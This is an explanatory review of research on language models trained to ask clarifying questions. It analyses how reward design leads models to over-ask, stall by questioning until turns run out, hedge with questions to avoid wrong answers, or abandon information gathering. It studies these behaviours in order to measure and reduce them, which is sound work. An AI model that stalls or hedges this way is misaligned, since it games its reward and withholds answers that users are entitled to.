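# Over-asking and stalling in language models trained to ask clarifying questions

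## What does it mean for a model to ask too much?

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user to find out what a request means or requires. Developers now train models to ask such questions, usually by running many practice conversations and rewarding those that end well. This training addresses most models' tendency to guess when a request leaves something out, but it may also teach them to ask too much. A model can learn to ask when nothing is missing, to keep asking once it knows enough, or to ask to avoid giving a wrong answer.

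Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from a dataset of financial questions. A user shows a model a company's tax table and asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (A carryforward is a past loss that the company can deduct from later taxable profit.) The table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means the end of 2019, for which the right answer is 73,260, but doesn't give a year. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the right answer depends on.

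The model can reply in four ways. It can guess a year and give one number without comment. It can ask which period the user means. It can give the figure for each year. Or it can answer under a stated assumption, such as "73,260, taking you to mean the end of 2019", which the user can correct. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, discuss the first three and argue that none is always best. A list of interpretations is tiresome on a small screen or by voice, some users dislike extra turns, and a guess may be good enough when little is at stake. Their model weighs the accuracy that a question would add against a penalty for asking.

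A clarifying question can also add a turn to the conversation without leading to a right answer. In one conversation from Li and colleagues, a model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model answers 131,028, a figure that wrongly combines the two years.

Now suppose the user had included "as of December 31, 2019" in the request. The request would then be clear, because it would already contain what the model needs. If the model still asked "Which period?", answering would take the user time, effort and attention (the user burden) but would only repeat the date they had already given.

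### Why developers train models to ask

Without special training, models rarely ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search queries with human labels for ambiguity. In one setting, the task was to answer the questions, and another model sorted the responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. In the other, the models only judged whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions; GPT-4 recognised 15%. When the task was to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4o recognised 80.3% of them and asked about 0.5%. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made most of the models ask even less.

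Su and Cardie conclude that models detect more ambiguity than their responses show, and suggest rewarding models for showing it. This calls for some care because, in their results, GPT-4o also misjudged 61.9% of the clear questions as ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 misjudged 51.8%. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so needlessly for about three in five clear questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model most likely to ask, asked slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

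Newer models also rarely ask for clarification. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, over half of which lacked critical information. Seven models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked about fewer than 11% of these incomplete queries, and larger models were not clearly better. Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, behave similarly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed parts of 48 computer tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on underspecified tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth.

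The guesses can cause harm. When Huang and colleagues left out the rules on what an agent was allowed to do, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke at least one of the missing rules every time. When the goal was missing, they succeeded in 12.5% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 36.6% if the agents that asked had received the full information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of system-administration tasks, found that unclear targets were the main source of actions on the wrong target.

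Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models guess rather than ask because of how annotators compare replies in standard preference training. Later work has largely adopted this explanation. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the model's next reply, and the model learns to produce replies like those ranked highly. Because annotators see only that one reply, they must compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet helped the user. They tend to prefer the answer, even if it assumes too much. Zhang, Knox and Choi also tested a remedy, which was to judge a question by what happens after the user replies.

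Researchers created several simulated users for each request, each with a different acceptable answer in mind. Each user replied to the model's question, the model answered, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer was scored the same way and won ties, so that the model would not learn to ask needless questions. The researchers compared this method with labels from a reward model trained on single replies, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls for both wrong and missing answers. Scoring by future turns raised F1 from 28.3 to 32.8 with Llama 2, from 30.9 to 36.5 with Llama 3 and from 29.5 to 33.9 with Gemma.

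In this comparison, models that asked a question every time did better than direct answering, even on the clear requests, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this to mean that questions help in general. But the simulated user had access to the expected answer, and its replies may have contained hints, since the experimenters discarded only those that contained the answer itself. If hints slipped through, the models were rewarded for questions that a real user would have found pointless.

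In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. They continued each one for a few turns with a simulated user and scored the result for task success, length and engagement. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

Simply instructing a model to ask works less well. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a template that made it ask first. It asked about every request, clear or not, and its answer score fell to 0.177, from 0.312 when it never asked. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear requests and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Wu and colleagues also found that a model whose prompt encouraged questions sometimes asked unnecessary ones.

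### How the training works

Recipes differ, but the one that Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, describe is typical.

1. Start with a question whose answer is known, and hide some of the details. In one of their examples, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with "chest pain". A checklist records what has gone.
2. The model in training reads the shortened request and replies with either a question or an answer.
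3. If it asks, a second language model plays the user. This simulated user holds the hidden details and reveals only those that the question asks for.
4. The exchange continues until the model answers or runs out of turns. A judge then compares the answer with the correct one and gives a score.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and the process starts again with another request.

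A dialogue-level reward scores the whole conversation. Zhao and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, add smaller scores for individual turns.

The simulated user is unusually patient. Li and colleagues tell theirs what the request really means but not the answer. It must reply in under 20 words, give only the one detail that the model asks about, and push back if the question is vague. It does not get annoyed or leave. Unless each question reduces the reward (a turn cost), the model can get as many replies as the turn limit allows without penalty.

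For the last step, many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that first served to train models in mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same request, and each attempt $i$ receives a score $r_i$. GRPO then works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

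Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while two further terms keep the model from changing too much at once. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the operating-loss question, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts ask for the year and answer correctly, one guesses 2019 and happens to be right, and two guess wrong. The average score is 0.6, which gives each correct attempt an $A_i$ of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The lucky guess earns as much credit as each attempt that asked. Over many requests, though, asking earns more credit on average than guessing because it leads to the right answer more often.

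The same arithmetic shows how needless questions can persist. If the request again includes the year and all five attempts answer correctly, each scores 1, even if three of them first ask which period the user means. Each score equals the average, so the update does not discourage those three questions.

### Over-asking, stalling and asking as a hedge

Over-asking means asking a question when the expected benefit of the reply is smaller than the burden on the user. The plainest case is asking about a clear request, but an underspecified request does not always justify a question either. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, includes some that justify asking and some that do not. For example, Meta's operating income could mean $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its main segment, the Family of Apps. Models often resolve that ambiguity correctly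 without help, and forcing them to ask can make their answers less accurate. But Workday's operating income grew by 126.8% under standard accounting rules and by 26% under the company's adjusted measure. The model cannot know which figure the user wants, and asking one question changes its answer from wrong to right.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports over-asking in dialogues where a model has to work out what a speaker is referring to. A model without clarification training was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version that never asked. The model's questions did not improve its accuracy, and they lowered its reward from 0.584 to 0.486.

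A model stalls when it keeps asking questions, or otherwise doesn't commit to an answer, after it has the information it needs. Its first question may have been a good one, but if the user replies "2019" and the model then asks whether the figure is for a report, and then whether the user wants some background, it is stalling. Zhao and colleagues measure one form of stalling by counting the conversations in which the model asks an unnecessary question after resolving every item on the checklist. A model can learn to stop at the right moment. With one training method in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, over 99% of the model's decisions followed the rule "ask as long as more than one candidate remains".

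Asking as a hedge means using a question to avoid being wrong. Suppose a request is clear but requires a calculation that the model often gets wrong. If the reward punishes wrong answers more than questions, training can favour asking, even though the user has nothing to add. The reward is enough to produce this behaviour, so the model need not intend it. Such a hedge is also over-asking, and it becomes stalling if the model repeats it. It differs from other cases in its cause, because the model asks when it is likely to answer wrongly, whether or not the user has left anything out.

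Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering. Its choices agreed with the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random. The choices agreed more (61.9%, against 55.4% at random) with a test under which the model should answer only if the request was clear and its direct answer would have been correct. So whether it asked seems to have depended more on how likely it was to be right than on the wording of the request. Zhang, Knox and Choi count this in the method's favour, and they are right to when the user's reply improves the answer, but when the reply adds nothing, the model is only hedging.

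In a deployed product, it is harder to tell useful questions from hedging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Complex requests usually leave more unsaid and are also easier to get wrong, so useful questions and hedging would both produce this pattern. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude "may ask unnecessary questions".

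## When does asking pay, for the user and for the reward?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is right if it answers now, and $q$ the chance that it is right if it asks first and answers after the reply. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-L$, and asking the question subtracts $c$ from the score.

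Answering now scores 1 with probability $p$ and $-L$ with probability $1-p$. The average is

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)p - L$$

Asking first replaces $p$ with $q$ and subtracts the cost, so its average is $(1+L)q - L - c$. This is the higher of the two when

$$(1+L)(q-p) > c$$

The factor is $1+L$ because each answer that the reply changes from wrong to right gains 1 point and avoids a loss of $L$.

In the operating-loss example, $p$ might be 0.5 and $q$ might be 0.95. Even if wrong answers carry no penalty, asking gains 0.45, so only a very burdensome question would fail the test. When the decision is closer, it depends on $L$ and $c$. Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $q$ is 0.97 and $L$ is 1. The gain is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04, so the model should ask if $c$ is 0 and answer if $c$ is 0.05. If the request and the model stay the same but a mistake does more harm, raising $L$ to 4, the gain becomes 5 × 0.02, or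 0.10, and the model should ask even if $c$ is 0.05.

This rule takes different values for the user and in training. For the user, $c$ is the real burden of replying and $L$ is the real harm of a wrong answer. In training, the developer sets $c$ and $L$ in the reward, and $p$ and $q$ depend on a simulated user. Training teaches over-asking when the rule favours a question under the training values but not under the user's. In the example with $L = 1$, a developer who leaves out the penalty for the extra turn rewards a question that a user with $c = 0.05$ would rather not receive.

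After each reply, the model makes the same choice again with a new $p$. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, another question can be worth at most $(1+L)(1-p)$. This limit is 0.10 when $p$ is 0.95 and $L$ is 1, and it falls as the model becomes surer of its answer.

### The value of information

Decision theorists call the left-hand side of the rule the value of information: the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in 1961, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for language models that covers any number of possible meanings and actions. The model holds a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. $V(b)$ is the expected score of the best action under that belief. If a question $x$ could draw various replies $y$,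 each leading to an updated belief $b_y$, then

$$\text{VoI}(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts when no question has a positive net value.

Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with unequal stakes, where identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. They compared the method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model felt confident enough, each tuned separately for every per-question penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 a model would have scored by never asking. The poor results at higher penalties may be due to the method's reliance on the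 model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. A model that overestimates $q$ will over-ask even if it follows the rule exactly.

If asking carries no penalty, the rule almost never favors stopping. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that information obtained without penalty cannot lower the expected score of a model that uses it properly. Averaged over all possible replies, the model's belief after a reply equals its present belief. The score of the best available action is a convex function of belief, so by Jensen's inequality its average after the reply is at least as high as its value now. The model can still give the answer it would have given without asking, and it changes that answer only when another looks better. A reward with no penalty per turn therefore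 gives such a model no reason to answer straight away. The proof assumes that the model interprets replies correctly. A model that misreads them can end up with $q$ below $p$, which may be why forced questions sometimes did harm in *FinInteract*.

Value of information also differs from reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the company's tax table showed the same carryforward for 2018 and 2019. Asking for the year would settle what the user meant but would not change the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this difference with two versions of one system, one that rated questions by how much they improved the answer and one that rated them by how much uncertainty they removed. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the first version reached a correctness score of 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions per conversation. The second scored 0.531 with 3.8 questions and, on its most permissive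 setting, 0.536 with 9.1.

### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to loosely follow something like the asking rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on when people ask for clarification. In the first, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

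With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure of the customer's taste. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. Those who were unsure tended to skip the question and list all four drinks, which took little effort.

The second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The 120 participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in different ways. Moving from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty raised it no further. The rating for simply acting kept falling. Some scenarios made a mistake more serious, for instance by having the participant break down a door with a sledgehammer. This raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points and lowered the rating for acting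 by 6.6. Higher stakes had the effect the rule predicts, but it was small compared with the effect of having any doubt at all.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the first experiment with a quantity called expected regret, which is what a person stands to lose on average by acting now rather than with full information. In the notation of the asking rule this is $(1+L)(1-p)$, the value of a question that settles everything. Their model makes the chance of asking rise smoothly with it:

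$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\text{regret}-c)}}$$

Fitting the model to the data gave $\tau = 3.6$ and $c = 0.18$. For an unsure bartender with eight drinks, the fitted regret is 0.32 and the formula gives a 62% chance of asking. With four drinks, the regret is 0.11 and the chance is 44%. In the model, then, the chance of asking rises gradually with regret. A version without a penalty for long answers fitted the data much worse.

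The experiments did not vary the burden of asking, so $c$ here is an estimate from choices that had other causes. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a question takes time and can make the asker look incompetent, and they suggest testing this with time pressure. Their participants were also the ones deciding whether to ask, so $c$ does not measure how much it bothers people to be asked.

### Computing the value of a question

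Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, which does the calculation explicitly before every reply and needs no extra training. They tested it on question answering.

1. The model proposes five things that the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it against each meaning. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one it imagines the reply under each meaning, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
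4. It subtracts the costs to the user of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks only if the best question still comes out ahead of answering.

Messages are penalized for length only when they exceed the number of words the user has agreed to read and write per message. Quadrupling the smallest limit raised the average number of questions from 1.9 to 5.6, but raised correctness only from 0.537 to 0.553. This is an example of the free-question problem, in which a system that isn't penalized for questions keeps asking them even when they help very little.

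On a benchmark of household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, while a model specially trained in clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In question answering, REVOIR's benefit is mostly that it asks fewer questions. A standard method in which Llama 3.1 8B alternates between reasoning and acting scored 0.541 for correctness with 3.8 questions. REVOIR on its smallest budget was about as accurate with half the questions, but it used four times the computation, at 10,600 tokens (word fragments) per conversation against 2,600. A developer who adopts REVOIR therefore uses more computation to spare the user's effort. Letting a model reason for longer is not a substitute, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low.

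REVOIR also accounts for what happens after a wrong answer. If the user can correct it, the model can learn what they meant by answering, and a mistake does less harm. On the largest budget, allowing corrections cut the average number of questions from 5.6 to 2.6. Users made 1.3 corrections per conversation, so they were still interrupted less overall. On the smallest budget, the total number of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

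The system looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another. Its tests also relied on simulated users. Nine people reviewed a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory, but they read finished conversations and did not answer any questions themselves.

### When never answering scores best

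The asking rule assumes that the model answers in the end. In some training set-ups, a conversation can instead run out of turns without an answer and score 0. Since answering scores $(1+L)p - L$ on average, never answering is better whenever

$$p < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This is the stalling condition. The threshold is 0.5 when $L$ is 1, 0.8 when $L$ is 4, and 0.9 when $L$ is 9.

If the model gets the difficult calculation in the earlier clear request right 60% of the time, whatever the user says, then answering scores −1 on average when $L$ is 4. Asking one pointless question and then answering scores −1 minus the penalty for the question, so the question only delays the loss. Asking until the turns run out scores 0. Hedging with questions therefore raises the score only if the model has some way to avoid the loss for good, such as a conversation that can end unanswered, or if the reward has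 another flaw, such as points for asking.

A small penalty per question does little to prevent stalling. If the model has to ask $n$ questions to reach the turn limit, and each is penalized by $c$, the success rate above which answering beats stalling falls to $(L-nc)/(1+L)$. With $L$ at 4 and five questions penalized by 0.05 each, this threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75, so the model with a 60% success rate still does better by stalling. A more direct remedy is to score an unanswered conversation at least as low as a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues do this in their reward, which gives −1 for a wrong final answer and −2 to a model still asking on the last turn.

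*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same threshold to encourage models to admit when they don't know. It proposes that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and match the penalty for errors to that level. A target of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 with a penalty of 9. Below the target, the model scores best by saying it doesn't know, which helps the user because they can then look elsewhere. But if the training set-up allows only questions and answers, the model can decline only by asking another question, and the user gets neither an answer nor a warning. Raising $L$ to discourage guessing therefore makes good questions more valuable, but it also widens the range of requests on which stalling scores better than answering.

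### Where the reward departs from the user's interest

Many rewards for clarification contain terms that the user's own calculation lacks. With primes for the values that apply in training, asking raises the expected score when

$$(1+L')(q'-p') + b + e > c'$$

Here $b$ is any bonus for the question itself and $e$ is any penalty for answering before asking. Neither term benefits the user. Five common design choices shift this inequality in favour of asking.

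**Questions carry no penalty.** If $c'$ is 0, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a question. The model can get such a gain even on a clear request, from a hint in the simulated user's reply or a second chance to think about the problem.

**Questions earn points of their own.** Zhao and colleagues give 0.8 points for a question about at least one missing detail on the checklist, and 1 point for a question that covers them all. A question that isn't about any item on the checklist loses 0.8. But the published formula counts an item even if the user has already supplied it, so a repeated question could earn the points again. And if the scores for each turn are added together, two questions that each cover half the checklist earn 1.6, while a single question that covers all of it earns 1.

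**The same reward can score an early right answer lower than a late wrong one.** An answer on any turn meant for gathering information scores −2, even if it is right, while a wrong answer on the last turn scores −1.

**Training contains no clear requests.** That penalty makes sense within Zhao and colleagues' training set, where an answer without any questions was premature because they had removed details from every request or, for a second model, added false claims. But "always ask first" and "ask when something is missing" earn identical scores on such a set, so nothing in training favors the second. Their model carried the habit over to clear requests to some extent. On one outside test, the share of clear tasks that it answered directly fell from 1.000 to 0.625.

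**Simulated users always reply helpfully.** This makes $q'$ higher than the $q$ that real users would provide. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, playing airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with the people and in up to 77.8% with the simulated users, which volunteered more details and showed no real frustration. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people. Four models built to imitate users produced lower success rates than the people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

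Real users can also leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that simulated users fail to represent the particular people whose willingness to continue declines, rather than being too nice across the board. In the example where $p$ is 0.95, $q$ is 0.97 and $L$ is 1, answering now scores 0.90 on average and asking a question with no penalty scores 0.94. If one user in twenty leaves when asked, and an abandoned conversation scores 0, asking drops to 0.893, which is slightly worse than answering now. A model cannot learn about this risk from simulated users who never leave.

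Rewarding questions or penalizing early answers does more harm than omitting a per-turn penalty, because it rewards needless questions instead of just leaving them unpunished. Each of these choices does more damage when the training set has no clear requests, on which a needless question would be easy to spot.

### Why a model may instead learn never to ask

A reward based only on the final answer has no bonus for questions, no penalty for early answers, and usually no per-turn penalty. By the free-information argument, it should encourage asking, but in practice it can also discourage it.

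One reason is that many such rewards set $L$ to 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward that only marks answers right or wrong does not penalise guessing. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences in visual puzzles. In one, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. After it has lifted two of four cups without success, one more lift would raise its chance of being right from a half to certainty. Looking again is the better policy, but half of the guesses succeed and earn full credit. On one set of games, the three models in the study gave between 64% and 97% of their answers before they had enough evidence. Training on the final answer made them less accurate on average.

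Sin and colleagues got better results by scoring each step against what the evidence supported at that moment. A guess between two remaining cups scored about −7 whether or not it was right, and lifting another cup scored close to 0. The share of premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. Lifting a cup burdens no one, so the puzzles omit the burden that a clarifying question puts on the user, but they involve the same decision about when to stop gathering information.

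Another reason is that a model may be unable to use the replies it gets. If it asks a good question and then ignores the answer, $q$ stays close to $p$, and the question shows no benefit in training. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that reinforce each other. Poor use of replies hides the value of good questions, and a lack of good questions leaves the model with few useful replies to learn from.

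Zou and colleagues used a medical task in which the model questions a simulated patient. Replacing all of the patient's replies with "Unknown" lowered the untrained model's score from 41.25 to 30.5. After training on the final answer, the model scored 61 with real replies and 55.5 without them, so the replies now added 5.5 points, down from 10.75. The model had become better at answering from the opening description and less likely to revise its answer. In a separate check, the researchers kept the questions fixed and passed the replies to a stronger system. The quality of the questions was then much more closely related to the final score, which suggests that many of the questions had been good and that the model had failed to use the replies well.

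A model may also ask too few questions during training to learn whether asking helps. In Su and Cardie's tests, GPT-4o asked about 0.5% of the time. If a model asks that rarely and makes five attempts at each request, only about one group of attempts in forty will contain a question. The other thirty-nine give GRPO no evidence on whether asking would have helped.

Models can suddenly stop gathering information during training. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a similar case with searches instead of questions to users. At step 300 of training on outcomes, 99.5% of runs included a search, but barely half of all runs produced a final answer. By step 400, no run included a search and 99.3% produced an answer. Skipping the search may have been the easiest way to finish. Accuracy fell from 26.0% at step 300 to 21.8% at step 400 and 19.2% at step 500.

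Zou and colleagues shift credit within each conversation towards questions that draw new information from the user. This raised final scores by up to 60 points across nine tasks. But new information isn't always needed, so a developer who uses this method to fix a model that asks too little has to watch for it collecting unnecessary details to earn credit.

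## How is unnecessary asking measured?

The simplest way to detect needless questions is to give a model clear requests and measure how often it asks a question anyway. The share of clear requests on which it does so is the clear-request ask rate. Some researchers report the complement, the direct-answer rate, which is the share of clear requests the model responds to without asking anything. Zhao and colleagues found a direct-answer rate of 0.625 after training, which is equivalent to a clear-request ask rate of 37.5%.

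A model that never asks gets a perfect score on either measure, so neither is very informative without the ask rate on underspecified requests. A conversation with one short question also counts the same as one with six under both measures. The tasks Zhao and colleagues used for this test have no reference answers, so a direct response counts in the model's favour even if it is wrong.

### Why base rates matter

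The clear-request ask rate does not reveal how many of a model's questions are needless. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how common underspecified requests are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are underspecified, $h$ the ask rate on those, and $f$ the clear-request ask rate. Among the requests that the model asks about, the share that were clear is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

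One trained model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones on a test set where 16% of requests were ambiguous. At those rates, about 61% of the requests it asked about would be clear, because clear requests were much more common. Out of 1,000 such requests, 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask about 160 × 0.873 = 139.7 of the ambiguous requests and 840 × 0.260 = 218.4 of the clear ones, and 218.4 / (139.7 + 218.4) is 0.61.

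With the same ask rates on clear and ambiguous requests, the share of questions that are unnecessary would be 23% if half of all requests were ambiguous and 85% if only 5% were. To bring this share below 10% on the original test set, the model would have to ask about fewer than 1.9% of clear requests.

Overall accuracy can mislead in the other direction. This model chooses correctly between asking and answering for 76% of the 1,000 requests. A model that never asked would be right for 84%, because that share of the requests is clear.

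The share of requests that are unclear varies in real use. Over half of the 5,000 assistant queries that Zhang, Bao and colleagues examined lacked critical information, and with that mix, fewer than a quarter of the requests this model asked about would be clear. A developer therefore needs to estimate the share from the product's own users, not from a benchmark, because a benchmark's designers choose its mix of clear and unclear requests.

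### Extra questions within a conversation

Zhao and colleagues measure stalling by the redundant questioning rate, the share of conversations in which the model asks a needless question after completing the checklist.

In the chest-pain example, the checklist has four items. A model adds to the rate if it asks about the patient's job after obtaining all four. It does not add to the rate if it obtains only three and then asks five questions about the job, or if it asks about the job first and obtains the four items afterwards.

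A model can even lower its rate by asking questions that fail to complete the checklist. For example, if one model completes the checklist in 20% of conversations and asks a needless question in 50% of those, its rate is 10%. If another completes it in 90% of conversations and asks a needless question in 20% of those, its rate is 18%. The second model looks worse but is much better at stopping. Dividing each rate by the share of conversations with a completed checklist gives 50% and 20%, which ranks the models correctly.

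Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, looked for a wider range of needless questions. They removed details from long office, coding and tool-use tasks and let agents question a simulated user. A language model then reviewed the transcripts and flagged a question as redundant if the agent repeated itself or asked for something the user had already provided, and as unnecessary if the task description still contained the answer. It also flagged excessive cost when an agent asked at least three questions and gained little from them.

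The judge found some kind of over-asking in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These percentages understate the differences because they leave out trials without questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 280 trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 132, so the judge flagged about 106 trials for GPT-5.2 and 11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

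Counting messages can also understate the burden. Agents often put several questions in one message, and the judge found problems with how GPT-5.2 worded its questions in 97% of the trials where it asked. The cost flag requires three questions, but every model in the main tests averaged fewer than two in the trials where it asked. Pu and colleagues also told the agents that critical information might be missing and to ask for it, which probably raised all of these figures.

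### Comparing questions with what they gain

A question can be relevant and new and still not be worth the user's time. Pu and colleagues therefore also report the gain per question, which is how much an agent's performance improves when it can ask questions, divided by the number it asks. On a set of tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. The gain per question was 7 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 17 for Sonnet, so Sonnet needed fewer than half as many questions for the same improvement.

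This average is a poor measure of whether the last few questions were worthwhile. When the prompt described the user as sitting nearby and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Sonnet gained more per question with the executive prompt, but the 142 extra questions it asked with the other prompt added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each. Whether those extra questions were worth asking depends on how much each one burdened the user.

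Regret is the score of the best possible policy minus the score of the model's policy, with a penalty for each question subtracted from both. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the penalty for a question is 0.05. If the model is certain to answer a clear request correctly, asking first lowers its score from 1 to 0.95, a regret of 0.05. In the operating-loss example, where a question raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.95, guessing scores 0 on average and asking scores 0.85. Guessing therefore has a regret of 0.85, equal to the total regret from 17 needless questions.

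Regret combines over-asking and guessing into one total, so a developer can't tell from it which of the two to fix. Calculating regret also requires knowing the best policy, so it suits artificial tasks in which researchers can compute that policy. For ordinary requests, they would have to estimate the chances of success and the burden on the user.

### Results when nothing important is missing

In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested agents that turn a written brief for a mechanical part into a specification for design software. Of their 50 briefs, 40 were complete, seven left out a fact that the agent needed, and three described impossible problems that it should refuse. GPT-6.1-Sol handled 44 briefs correctly when it could not ask questions. When it could question a script that held the intended specification, it handled all 50 correctly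 but asked 59 questions, 45 of them about complete briefs. It asked at least one question about 26 of the 40 complete briefs, a clear-request ask rate of 65%.

Five of the six corrections were on incomplete briefs, where the agent had guessed a missing fact. The sixth was on a complete brief, to which the agent had added unrequested supports.

Yang and Wang then had the agent mark each value in its specification with its source and allowed questions only about values it had marked as assumed. The number of questions fell from 59 to 6, with none about complete briefs, but correct outcomes fell from 50 to 47. Under the asking rule, giving up three correct outcomes to avoid 53 questions pays off only if

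$$53c > 3(1+L)$$

With $L = 1$, the burden of each question would have to exceed about 11% of the value of a correct specification. That is a lot for a short question about a part that someone may manufacture. But the loss of three outcomes could be due to chance, since three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if the restriction had no effect.

The restriction was also more necessary for some models than for others. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and got 46 briefs right. Asking could have prevented only two of its four errors.

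Some of the 45 questions may have been necessary. Yang and Wang did not check whether each brief already contained the answer, so the briefs they considered complete may have had gaps.

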